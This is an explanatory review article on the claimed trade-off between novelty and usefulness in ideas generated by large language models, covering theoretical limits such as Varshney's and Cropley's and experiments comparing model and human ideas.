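# The trade-off between novelty and usefulness in ideas generated by large language models

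## What novelty and usefulness mean, and what counts as a trade-off

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing, and they write by making repeated predictions. People now use them to come up with ideas for products, advertisements, experiments and whole research projects. Researchers usually score each idea on how new it is and how useful it would be. Many report that the two scores move in opposite directions, so that a model's sensible ideas are obvious and its striking ones can't be carried out. This is usually called the novelty–usefulness trade-off, but the term covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

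Novelty and usefulness come from psychology, where together they make up the "standard definition" of creativity. The psychologists Runco and Jaeger traced the definition's history in a 2012 article. *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) quotes their wording, "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) gives an airplane made of cinderblocks as an example of something original but useless, and a reinvented wheel as an example of something useful but unoriginal. Other terms for usefulness listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand".

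Most of the disagreement over the definition concerns usefulness. The psychologist Robert Weisberg would drop it because people's judgments of value change over time, and judgments of creativity would change with them. In 1955 Barron argued for keeping it because a rare answer can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion, and a test of originality alone could count all of these as creative. His argument probably applies more strongly to language models than to people, since a model can generate any number of rare strings of words. Abraham also recalls an older suspicion that novelty and usefulness conflict. Eysenck held that people become more original as they pay less attention to relevance.

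### New compared with what, useful for what

One example of a product idea is a desk lamp for students that dims whenever the phone leaves its dock. An example of a research idea is to estimate how far to trust an LLM's answer by asking the question in five languages and counting how often the answers agree.

Novelty is how far an idea differs from what already exists, so a claim of novelty means little without a stated comparison. The lamp may be new to the student who rates it but familiar to a lamp manufacturer. If a model proposes it every time someone asks for study gadgets, it is ordinary for that model, even if no shop sells it. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas new to whoever produced them and ideas new in all of human history. They study only what is new to the model, because they can check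 that against a record of its earlier answers, while novelty in history is nearly impossible to check outside narrow cases such as open mathematical conjectures.

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) separately measures the share of a model's research steps that differ from all its own earlier steps and the share that depart from existing knowledge. Even the first measure depends on how finely researchers compare steps. If a model changes a training setting to 0.01 and later changes the same setting to 0.001, the later step counts as new if they compare exact values, but as a repeat if they compare only which setting changed.

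Usefulness is how well an idea serves its purpose. It includes feasibility, or whether someone can carry out the idea with realistic means, and effectiveness, or whether the idea then works. The lamp is feasible because it needs little more than a switch in the dock and a dimmer, but it is ineffective if students just turn on the ceiling light. The five-language test takes an afternoon of queries, but it is ineffective if the model repeats the same mistake in every language.

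Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, measure feasibility and effectiveness separately. They measure feasibility with LLM judges, which are language models that a researcher prompts to score or compare ideas. These judges see only the written proposal. To measure effectiveness, they use an automated system that implements ideas and records the results on benchmark tests. Measuring both matters because a good proposal can turn into a poor project. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas that came from either other experts or an LLM. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after the work for the LLM's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The ideation-execution gap is this fall in scores between the written proposal and the finished project.

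Experiments on models often measure quality, a general rating of a text's merit, instead of usefulness. Albalak and colleagues explicitly replace effectiveness with quality, which they score using a program trained to rate answers. A fluent, well-organized description of the lamp could score high even though nobody has built one. So when an experiment raises novelty without lowering quality, the ideas may still have become less useful.

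Diversity, which is easily confused with novelty, is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so a single idea cannot have it. Ten copies of one outlandish idea are novel but not diverse. A model's answers can also vary more around the same familiar idea, which makes them more diverse but on average hardly more novel. Researchers often measure both properties with embedding distance, which compares texts by converting each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Albalak and colleagues take one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and cap the result at 1, so texts whose vectors point the same way are at distance 0, and texts whose vectors are at a right angle or more are at distance 1. An irrelevant answer can score as high on this measure as an inventive one.

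### Three claims under one name

The correlation claim is that, within a collection of ideas, the more novel ones tend to be less useful. Testing it means scoring many ideas on both qualities and computing the correlation, which runs from −1 (the scores move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no link) to 1. Published figures vary. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* cites earlier work that found a modest but consistent inverse link, and cautions against reading a fixed trade-off into it. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, found a correlation of −0.49 between the originality and the utility of language models' answers. Yu and colleagues found correlations between feasibility and a novelty score based on related papers of only −0.09 across 2,708 research ideas and −0.24 when methods were compared by their average scores. Noise accounts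 for some of the spread, since even expert raters often disagree about the same proposal, which pulls correlations toward zero.

Novelty and usefulness can also correlate negatively when neither limits the other. Suppose a team discards every idea that is neither novel nor useful. Any remaining idea with little novelty must be useful, so the scores correlate negatively even if they were unrelated in the full pool. Mixing different kinds of idea can have the same effect. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the most feasible ideas came from The AI Scientist, an automated research system, and annotators found that it mostly proposed studies and resources such as datasets. Two of the other systems almost always proposed new techniques. Studying something that exists may be easier than building something that does not, though Yu and colleagues do not establish how much of the pattern this explains.

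The pressure claim, that pushing a model toward novelty makes its ideas less useful, is the one that matters to anyone choosing a model's settings. Testing it requires an experiment that compares results with and without the push, using the same model, tasks and rating procedure. Schapiro and colleagues ran one. They scaled up selected weights (the internal numbers that training sets), choosing those that mattered for prompts like "Surprise me" but mattered less for prompts like "Be precise". Human raters then found the models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original and more surprising, but less useful. That result covers only one way of pushing, and another might reduce usefulness less. A model's best idea may also improve even if its average idea gets worse.

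A much stronger claim, the limit claim, is that no system, present or future, can exceed a certain combination of novelty and usefulness. Measurements alone cannot establish this, because the next system might exceed the supposed limit. Establishing it requires a proof from stated assumptions. Theorists have offered arguments of that kind, and the dispute is then about whether real models satisfy the assumptions. Refuting a limit at a stated level is easier, since one system beyond it is enough.

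### Moving the frontier

Suppose judges score three methods of generating ideas from 0 to 10. Method A gets 4 for novelty and 8 for usefulness, method B gets 6 and 6, and method C gets 8 and 3. The best method depends on how much each score should count. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to one, and a zero on either score gives zero overall. With equal weights, B comes first at 6.0, against 5.7 for A and 4.9 for C. With a weight of 0.7 on usefulness, which Kim and Runco suggest for an East Asian context, A comes first at 6.5.

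A frontier lets the researcher put off that choice. One method beats another outright if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of methods that no other beats outright, and A, B and C are all on it. Hypervolume turns the frontier into a single number. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) draws a box for each method from a chosen reference point to the method's scores, and defines the hypervolume as the area that the boxes cover together. With the reference point at zero on both scores, A's box covers 4 × 8 = 32. B adds a strip 2 wide and 6 high, or 12, and C adds a strip 2 wide and 3 high, or 6, for a total of 50.

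Now somebody builds method D, which scores 7 and 7. It beats B on both.

| Methods on the frontier | Area, strip by strip | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| A (4, 8), B (6, 6), C (8, 3) | 32 + 12 + 6 | 50 |
| A (4, 8), D (7, 7), C (8, 3) | 32 + 21 + 3 | 56 |
| E (8, 8) alone | 64 | 64 |

Adding D moves the frontier outward, and anyone who used B would do better to switch to D. D changes how much usefulness is lost for each point of novelty gained, but the trade-off remains. Moving from A to D gains three points of novelty and loses one of usefulness, while moving from D to C gains one more point of novelty and loses four of usefulness. The trade-off among these methods would vanish only if a single method matched or beat all the others on both scores, as an imagined method E with 8 on both would. It would return as soon as someone added a bolder method that scored, say, 9 for novelty and 5 for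 usefulness.

Yu and colleagues compared five ways of generating research ideas with the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. Their own system beat a plain single prompt on both originality (6.75 against 6.38) and feasibility (4.97 against 4.38). It still sat on a frontier along which higher originality came with lower feasibility. One system on the frontier scored 7.16 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility, while others were more feasible and less original than Yu and colleagues' system. These scores are averages from LLM judges, and Yu and colleagues say the frontier describes those averages without establishing statistically that one method beats another.

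Hypervolume can rise even when a new method beats none of the existing ones. A method at 10 and 1 would lift the original 50 to 52 just by extending the frontier. The reference point matters too, as *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns. Measured from (3, 2) instead of zero, A, B and C cover 16 and adding D raises that to 22, so the same improvement is a gain of 37.5 percent instead of 12 percent. Schapiro and colleagues report a hypervolume gain of 15.2 percent that was not statistically significant, and the size of such a percentage depends partly on the reference point.

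### How a model arrives at its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, then the process repeats with the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "A brick can serve as a", and the model gives "doorstop" 60 percent, "paperweight" 30 percent and "drum" 10 percent. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program raises each one to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 2 makes them about 47, 33 and 19 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 78, 20 and 2 percent. A high temperature therefore makes "drum" more likely, but also silly words, because the setting uses only the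 probabilities. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least likely tokens before the draw.

The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and match people's preferences. In Albalak and colleagues' version of post-training, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward score, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. Post-trained models tend to repeat the same few answers. When Schapiro and colleagues asked six of them to list words as unrelated to one another as possible, each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most frequent words in all three model families.

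### Hallucination and memorization

Mukherjee and Chang (2023) gave an early statement of the trade-off for language models in *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI*. They argue that too much weight on novelty produces hallucination, meaning falsehoods that a model presents with unjustified confidence. In their example, a model writing an article on underwater cities makes up a corrosion-proof building material and species of sea life. Too much weight on usefulness produces memorization, as when a model asked for an original story opens with the first line of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. They attribute both faults to the way models learn patterns from examples, without explicit rules that separate fact from fiction, so that a model has no clear boundary between what is established and what it has just put together.

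Mukherjee and Chang's claim about hallucination is more convincing than their claim about memorization. They count relevance to the context as part of usefulness, and a passage copied from Dickens is not useful to someone who asked for a new story, so memorization seems to fail on both novelty and usefulness. Some hallucinations aren't novel in an interesting sense either, since a false date in a biography is wrong but conventional. Their argument is a version of the pressure claim described above. They don't argue for a limit, and they cite Airbnb, the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and Google's PageRank as ideas that were both novel and useful. They also ran no experiment, so their advice to find the right balance for each field assumes that more of one property means less of the other.

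## Theoretical arguments for a limit

Mukherjee and Chang did not go as far as claiming a limit, but Lav Varshney, an engineer who led the work on IBM's recipe generator Chef Watson, tried to prove one. Chef Watson generated large numbers of recipes (10,000 for a single plantain dessert), predicted how surprising and how pleasant each would be, and ranked them. In his lecture slides *On Data-Driven Creativity* (2017), Varshney asked whether every such system has a limit, as every engine has Carnot's limit on its efficiency. The slides give the formulas, and a journal article, *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, followed in 2019.

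### Varshney's trade-off curve

In Varshney's model, an artifact is a set of components from a fixed list, as a recipe is a set of ingredients. A list of 20 ingredients allows 2^20 combinations, or about a million. A function q gives each artifact a quality score, which plays the part of usefulness. Another function, s, scores its novelty compared with the artifacts that people in the field already know, which Varshney calls the inspiration set and writes as Θ. How an algorithm works inside doesn't matter. All that counts is the probability P with which it produces each artifact. The limit is

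S(Q) = max E[s(A, Θ)], over every P for which E[q(A)] ≥ Q.

Here A is the artifact the algorithm produces on a given try, and E is the average over many tries. So S(Q) is the highest average novelty any algorithm can reach while keeping its average quality at Q or above.

Varshney's main measure of novelty is Bayesian surprise, or how far an artifact shifts an observer's beliefs. If P(b) is the probability that the observer gives to belief b beforehand, and P(b | a) the probability after seeing artifact a, then

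s(a) = Σ P(b | a) log2 [P(b | a) / P(b)], summed over all beliefs b.

The score is zero when the artifact changes nothing. Its average over an algorithm's output equals the mutual information between the artifacts and the beliefs, a standard quantity in information theory. S(Q) then has the same form as Claude Shannon's capacity-cost curve, which gives the most information a channel can carry when the sender's average use of a resource, such as power, is capped. Varshney's version replaces that cap with a floor on quality.

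Suppose a machine can make only two desserts, a brownie with a quality of 10 and a garlic sorbet with a quality of 2. For simplicity, suppose also that each dessert leaves the diner with an entirely different belief and the diner knows how often the machine makes each. A dessert that the machine makes with probability p then gives the diner log2(1/p) bits of surprise.

| Share of brownies | Average quality | Average surprise (bits) |
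|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 8.0 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

A quality floor of 6 or lower doesn't reduce the maximum surprise, because the even mix already meets it and no other mix is more surprising. Above 6, each additional point of quality reduces surprise by more than the one before. If somebody invents a lemon tart that also has a quality of 10, a machine that alternates brownies and tarts has an average quality of 10 and an average surprise of 1 bit, which was impossible without the tart. The curve therefore depends heavily on which good artifacts the list of components allows, and nobody can write out such a list, with quality scores, for something like research proposals.

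By definition, the curve never rises, because a higher floor on quality removes some algorithms and the best of those left can't beat the best of the full set. The definition doesn't guarantee that the curve falls. The equality with mutual information holds only if the diner's expectations match what the machine makes, so it measures novelty relative to the machine's usual output. The brownie is therefore no surprise once the machine makes nothing else. If novelty instead means distance from a fixed body of existing work, each artifact has a fixed score. A single artifact that scored highest on both novelty and quality would then remove the trade-off, since an algorithm could produce it every time. The theorem doesn't rule out such an artifact, and it bounds only averages over an algorithm's output.

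The model is more informative about how a field ages. Adding a savory dessert to a cookbook of 10 desserts, one of them savory, raises the savory share from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, and the Bayesian surprise between the old and new proportions is about 0.044 bits. Adding one to a cookbook of 1,000 desserts, 100 of them savory, produces a surprise nearly 7,000 times smaller. Varshney concludes that the curve moves inward as a field matures. If the cookbook had no savory desserts, the old probability would be zero and the formula would give infinite surprise. In slides, Varshney connects this case to the discovery of new components and asks whether such discoveries produce a different kind of creativity from recombination. The limit covers only combinations of known parts, so it does not apply to a scientist who adds a new ingredient to the list.

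The model isn't specific to language models, and a University of Illinois page describes the aim as a limit on any system, "human, machine, or hybrid". The limit therefore can't explain why an LLM's ideas would be less novel or less useful than an expert's. Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, state that on average "higher quality implies lower novelty and vice versa". This is true only of algorithms already on the curve, since an algorithm below it can improve in both quality and novelty.

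In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues pushed models toward novelty and found that usefulness dropped. They call the drop "an expected byproduct" of the push and cite Varshney's limit as predicting it. But the limit predicts a drop only if the models were already at it, and nobody has located it for suggested uses of everyday objects. The negative correlations in the paper, including one of −0.64 between surprise and utility, describe the models' answers, not the best possible ones.

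Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020), in *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, suggest that more novel artifacts may tend to be worse because people find large creative leaps harder to understand and appreciate. They measure the size of a leap, and so the artifact's novelty, as the length of the shortest chain linking all its components. In one example, the components are the spices in a pastry mixture, and two spices are close if they share many flavor compounds, as clove and lavender flower do. They show that an algorithm that draws components from a wider spread produces longer chains on average, but they ran no tests on people, so it remains a conjecture that people appreciate artifacts with longer chains less.

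### The 0.25 ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims that LLM creativity has a ceiling that people can exceed. The University of South Australia (2025) reported this ceiling as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and quoted Cropley as saying that a skilled artist can occasionally make something original and effective but "An LLM never will." The article, "'The Cat Sat on the …?' Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity", appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour*.

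*A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) describes Cropley's argument, which scores creativity as effectiveness times novelty. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very likely, so it counts as effective but not novel, while "red wrench" is unlikely and counts as novel but not effective. If effectiveness is the word's probability p and novelty is 1 − p, creativity is p(1 − p). A word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.09, and so does one with a probability of 0.1. The highest possible score is 0.25, at p = 0.5, because p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², and a square is never negative. Cropley then matches 0.25 to a scale of human creativity and finds that it falls at the boundary between everyday amateurs and professionals.

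The algebra is correct, but the limit of 0.25 applies to anything scored this way, including *Hamlet*, because the scoring defines novelty as one minus effectiveness. Human creators can score above 0.25 only if their novelty and effectiveness vary separately, and in that case the comparison uses different scales for people and models. Dolan notes that treating novelty as the inverse of effectiveness is a simplification, but the whole result depends on it.

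That leaves the premise that a likely word is a useful one. It holds well enough where only one answer is right and the model knows it, as in the last step of an easy sum. It fails in several ordinary cases:

- A question can have many good answers. If ten uses for a brick are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 0.1, the premise makes every one of them 90 percent useless.
- Different words can express one idea. A model that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" makes each look less effective than if English had only one of the words.
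- A false continuation can be the likeliest one. "Humans use only ten percent of their" leads naturally to "brains", and the completed sentence is a myth.

The formula is also hard to extend from words to ideas. An idea takes a hundred words or more to describe, and if each word had a probability of 0.9, a hundred-word description would have a probability of about 0.00003. The formula would therefore make nearly everything a model writes almost perfectly novel and almost perfectly useless if it were applied to whole texts. Applying it to single words doesn't capture what makes an idea novel. Once a model has written that a brick can serve as a drum, for example, the rest of the explanation can be entirely predictable even though the idea is unusual.

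Novelty and effectiveness also depend on different probabilities. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that the best choices in fiction are improbable to a reader who lacks the context and almost inevitable given all of it. In their example, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective insults a woman he takes for a call girl made up to look like a film star, and she turns out to be the star. Few viewers expect this, though it follows from everything the film has established about the detective and his partner. Zou and Xu measure the difference as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about a choice X before the constraints Y are known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a choice has a probability of 0.01 without the constraints and 0.9 with them. If novelty is one minus the first probability and effectiveness is the second, the scores are 0.99 and 0.9,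 and Cropley's product is 0.89.

Zou and Xu tested the idea on 20 pairs of literary passages, using word probabilities from a small open model. Each pair had a good passage and a systematically degraded version of it, and the good passage had the higher mutual information in all 20. The test is weak because they made the worse versions themselves, and damaging a passage is likely to make it fit its context less well. The argument against Cropley's premise doesn't depend on this test.

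A much weaker version of Cropley's claim would still hold. A program that always picks the most likely next word will tend to produce conventional text, and Dolan notes that the analysis assumes either this method or simple sampling. It doesn't cover a system that generates many candidates and picks among them, or a person who edits what the model writes.

### Valid output and breadth

Computer scientists have proved a firmer limit, though it concerns diversity more than novelty. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the player also knows. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, so that every valid string eventually appears. After each one, the player must produce a valid string that hasn't yet appeared. The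 player wins if it eventually stops making mistakes. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a player often can't work out which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can still win, for any list of candidates that can be numbered one, two, three and so on.

Every output in this game must be new compared with the examples, and from some point on every output is also valid, so novelty doesn't reduce validity in the long run. However, the winning method loses breadth, meaning that it covers less of the language, because it avoids invalid outputs by moving to narrower and narrower candidates. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) uses the same learning theory to propose definitions of novelty and of creativity that transforms a field, but it presents these as preliminary results and doesn't derive a limit from them.

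A simple example shows why breadth is hard to achieve. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and the sets of all integers from −1 upward, from −2 upward, and so on. A player that always names a positive number bigger than any so far never makes a mistake, because every candidate contains all the positive numbers, but it never names a negative one. Now suppose the player's repertoire must eventually match the opponent's set exactly. The opponent reveals numbers from −1 upward until the player settles on the set that starts at −1. The player must do so eventually, because that set could be the answer. The opponent then reveals −2, waits for the player to settle on the set that starts at −2, then does the same with −3, and so on. Over the whole game the opponent reveals every integer, so the answer is the full set, but the player never settles on it. A player that guessed the full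 set early would produce invalid numbers if the true set started at −1.

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that this conflict between validity and full breadth holds for many lists of candidates and for a large class of models, including ones that predict the next token. Their proof assumes that the learner sees only valid examples, and they also show that the conflict disappears when the learner sees invalid strings labeled as such. The learner can then go down the list and keep the first candidate that fits all the evidence. Every wrong candidate differs from the right one on some string, and that string will eventually appear with its label, so each wrong candidate is eventually ruled out. Since post-training gives a model feedback on bad answers, they suggest that it could reduce falsehoods and repetitiveness together.

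The result is also weaker when full breadth isn't required. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Fan Wei, 2025) measures breadth as the share of a language's strings, listed in a fixed order, that a player produces in the long run. With earlier methods, this share could be zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that always covers at least one eighth while staying valid, and later raised this to one half. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can produce the other half first.

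These theorems treat every valid string as equally good, set no limit on how long the player may make mistakes, and do not account for whether an output resembles the examples. They show that learning from valid examples alone can force a choice between valid output and wide coverage. A model that gives up diversity to keep its output valid could still occasionally produce an idea that is both novel and useful.

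### A test on artificial concepts

In the first version of *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (September 2025), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues looked for Varshney's trade-off in models they trained themselves. They built a random graph of 17,576 made-up concepts, each a string of three capital letters from AAA to ZZZ, and joined them with 52,728 links, so that each concept had about six neighbors. They labeled each link with one of the 26 lowercase letters. An idea was a path through this graph from a starting concept to a goal.

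The constraints on the path stand for usefulness. A query gives a start u, a goal v, a set I of labels that the path must include and a set X that it must avoid. A path that visits v0, v1, …, vk along links labeled l1, …, lk is useful if

v0 = u, vk = v, every step is a real link, I ⊆ {l1, …, lk}, and X ∩ {l1, …, lk} = ∅.

Required labels represent elements of a research plan such as a proper comparison method, and forbidden labels represent unrealistic assumptions or unaffordable steps. Schapiro and colleagues score novelty on a graded scale rather than only checking whether a path appeared in the training data, and they divide the score by the average for single-step paths with the same number of constraints. They trained models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early LLM. The test queries had shortest paths of one to six steps and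 zero to five constraints. Each model generated one path per query by always choosing the most likely next token.

At all three model sizes, novelty fell as the number of constraints rose. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "a fundamental characteristic of today's LLMs", that it might affect much larger models too, and that it could explain the ideation-execution gap.

Much of the fall could come from the task itself. Two concepts in a graph like this have roughly 3,400 ten-step routes between them, counting those that never immediately reverse a step. Forbidding one label removes about a third of these routes, and requiring one label removes about two thirds. Three forbidden and two required labels leave about 120. If each query keeps the earlier constraints and adds one, the most novel remaining route can't be more novel than the best one before. A solver that always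 gave the most novel valid route would therefore also show a downward trend.

The way Schapiro and colleagues made the queries sets a minimum size for this effect. They started from a shortest path, then chose the required labels from those it used and the forbidden labels from those it didn't. The original path therefore satisfies every constraint added later, and the constraints only remove alternatives to it. The experiment doesn't compare each model's answer with the most novel valid path for the same query, which would separate the effect of the task from that of the models. Dividing by the score for single-step paths probably helps little, since those paths had few alternatives to lose.

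That also weakens the argument from size. If the task causes the fall, models of every size should show it, so its persistence from 1 million to 100 million parameters isn't evidence of a flaw in LLMs. Size did change how the models failed. The smaller ones mostly invented links or concepts that don't exist, while at 100 million parameters such inventions were much rarer, about as common as paths that broke the rules in other ways. Among the 100-million-parameter models, those with about eight layers scored highest on a combined measure of creativity, and much shallower or deeper ones did considerably worse. Most of the models must therefore have been well short of whatever ceiling the task has.

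The training also did not reward novel routes. The training paths came from a search that returns a shortest valid path, and choosing the most likely token at each step favors whatever was most typical of those paths. Schapiro and colleagues cite work by Khona and colleagues, who found in a similar graph task that models prefer the shortest path when many are available, and that changing the temperature trades accuracy against diversity. The experiment therefore tests how novelty changes as usefulness becomes harder to achieve, in models that were not trained to be novel. A model trained to look for unusual routes might start with more novelty and lose it faster, or it might lose less. Schapiro and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic data may not represent real creative work and that modern models are far larger than theirs.

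The October 2026 revision, which gave the paper its present title, centers on a different study, a benchmark called KOMBINE that covers 35 LLMs and 75 people. Its abstract and introduction list eight findings, none of which is a trade-off between novelty and usefulness.

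## Human ratings of product and everyday ideas

Researchers usually ask people to rate ideas such as a gadget or a new use for a brick, because these can't be scored exactly the way made-up concepts in a graph can. In a typical comparison, people and a model answer the same request, and raters score the mixed answers without knowing where each came from. Researchers can use these ratings to test the correlation claim and to see how models' ideas differ from people's.

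### Product ideas for students

In 2021, 50 MBA students at a US university proposed physical products that could sell to college students for 50 dollars or less. Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023), in *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, compared 200 of their ideas, picked at random, with 200 ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the GPT-4 ideas came from the same request that the students had received. For the other half, the model also saw a few ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, from "definitely would not" (0 percent) to "definitely would" (100 percent). A second panel rated how novel each product was compared with others they had seen. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, give these figures in the journal version of the study:

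| Source of ideas | Purchase intent | Novelty | Ideas among the 40 most wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 40.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4, same request (100) | 46.4% | 36.7% | 15 |
| GPT-4, with past successes (100) | 49.3% | 36.1% | 20 |

Better wording probably explains little of GPT-4's lead over the students. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and recruited new raters. Purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant.

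The students' lead on novelty was real but small. All three averages lie between "slightly novel" (25 percent) and "moderately novel" (50 percent). The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a creative entrepreneur and said that the products need not exist yet, but they didn't ask for novelty. The result therefore describes GPT-4's default ideas, and a different request might have produced more novel ones.

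Across the 400 individual ideas, the correlation between novelty and purchase intent was only −0.08 and not statistically significant, although the averages suggest a trade-off, with GPT-4 ahead on purchase intent and the students ahead on novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues also split the ideas at the median on each score. Students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas in the upper half on both. GPT-4 had more ideas that people wanted but found familiar, while the students had more that people found novel but didn't want.

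Purchase intent measures only part of usefulness. For example, GPT-4 proposed a chair that turns into a desk, a lounge chair or a bed. A rater can want that chair without considering whether anyone could make it for under 50 dollars, and the prompt had said that ideas need not be clearly feasible.

Other early comparisons found similar results for usefulness but not for novelty. INFORMS's *Enhance Innovation by Boosting Idea Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) reviewed four of them, including Girotra and colleagues' study. When Boussioux and colleagues asked for business ideas that reuse materials, GPT-4's ideas scored higher on financial and environmental value, and human experts' ideas higher on novelty. Haase and Hanel found models and people about equally original on the alternative uses task, a standard psychological test in which people list unusual uses for an object such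 as a brick. Terwiesch and colleagues also cite a study of packaging ideas by Joosten and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's ideas scored higher than professionals' on both novelty and customer benefit, although only one expert judged the novelty.

### Whether people face the same trade-off

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven LLMs to invent new features for everyday products such as backpacks and cars. Half of the ideas had to start from an unmet need, and the other half had to apply a property of a randomly assigned source, such as a cactus or a tornado, to the product. The people produced 1,400 ideas in total, and so did the models. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote all of them as short, plain descriptions so that raters couldn't use style to tell human ideas from model ideas. About ten people rated each idea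 from 1 to 5 on originality, feasibility with current technology, utility (how much it would benefit users) and whether it deserved investment.

Here the models' ideas were rated more original, more useful and more worthy of investment than people's, and people's ideas were rated higher only on feasibility. People's ideas averaged 2.57 for originality when they started from a need, and every model scored higher. Their average was 2.93 when the ideas started from a random source, compared with 3.83 for o3 and 3.76 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

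Several differences could explain why raters found models' ideas less novel than people's in the Wharton comparison but more novel here. Liu and colleagues used newer models, fixed the product in advance and explicitly asked for something novel. Their human participants were online volunteers who worked on ten products, whereas the MBA students were taking a course in product design. The two results are compatible, but together they rule out any general statement that models' product ideas are less novel than people's.

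The ratings show a strong trade-off between originality and feasibility, with a correlation of −0.74 across all the ideas, but the correlation between originality and utility was only −0.08. Noise in the ratings does not explain the weak correlation with utility. Liu and colleagues estimated the reliability of the ratings at 0.81 for originality and 0.73 for utility, where 1 means no noise. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, changes −0.08 only to about −0.10.

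The figure for feasibility may overstate how strongly it trades off with originality, because the same people scored both. A rater who had never seen anything like a car with tentacles could rate it high on originality and low on feasibility for the same reason. Liu and colleagues point out that people judge feasibility against the solutions they can currently imagine. Early skeptics of computer art, for instance, pictured robot arms holding brushes. Engineers who tried to build the products might find a weaker trade-off.

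More original ideas tended to be less useful both among people's ideas and among models' ideas, and the link was stronger for people. Liu and colleagues compared the most original tenth of ideas from each group. Among ideas that started from a need, the human ones were less original but about as useful and feasible. Among ideas that started from a random source, the human ones matched the models' on originality but scored 0.81 points lower on utility and 0.26 lower on feasibility. One person, assigned a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for utility.

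Liu and colleagues think people tend to borrow a source's appearance, while models tend to borrow its mechanism. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. The first author scored all 1,400 ideas with a random source on whether they carried over an appearance or a mechanism. Models' ideas scored mostly near the mechanism end and people's near the appearance end, and human ideas that borrowed a mechanism tended to have higher utility. This evidence depends on one coder who knew the hypothesis. The volunteers may also have borrowed appearances because they put in little effort, although models told to answer like a lazy person still mostly borrowed mechanisms.

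The random source is also a test of the pressure claim. It made people's ideas more original, but the most original of those ideas were much less useful than the models'. It did not make the models' ideas more original overall. Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained, and only when the source was remote from the product. With the most distant tenth of the pairings, their ideas scored 0.24 points higher on originality than ideas that started from a need. Liu and colleagues suggest that a random source adds less for models because they already reach fairly remote associations without help.

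### Whether the early pattern holds

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, don't consistently favor models or people. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 100 comparisons of the two, expressing each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled result was −0.05, practically no difference. But the estimated true effect varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 1, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Models scored 0.86 higher than people on the alternative uses task and 0.72 lower in creative writing. Models also scored 0.92 higher than laypeople, but slightly lower than participants from academia. Correcting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature moved the overall figure to 0.36 in the models' favor.

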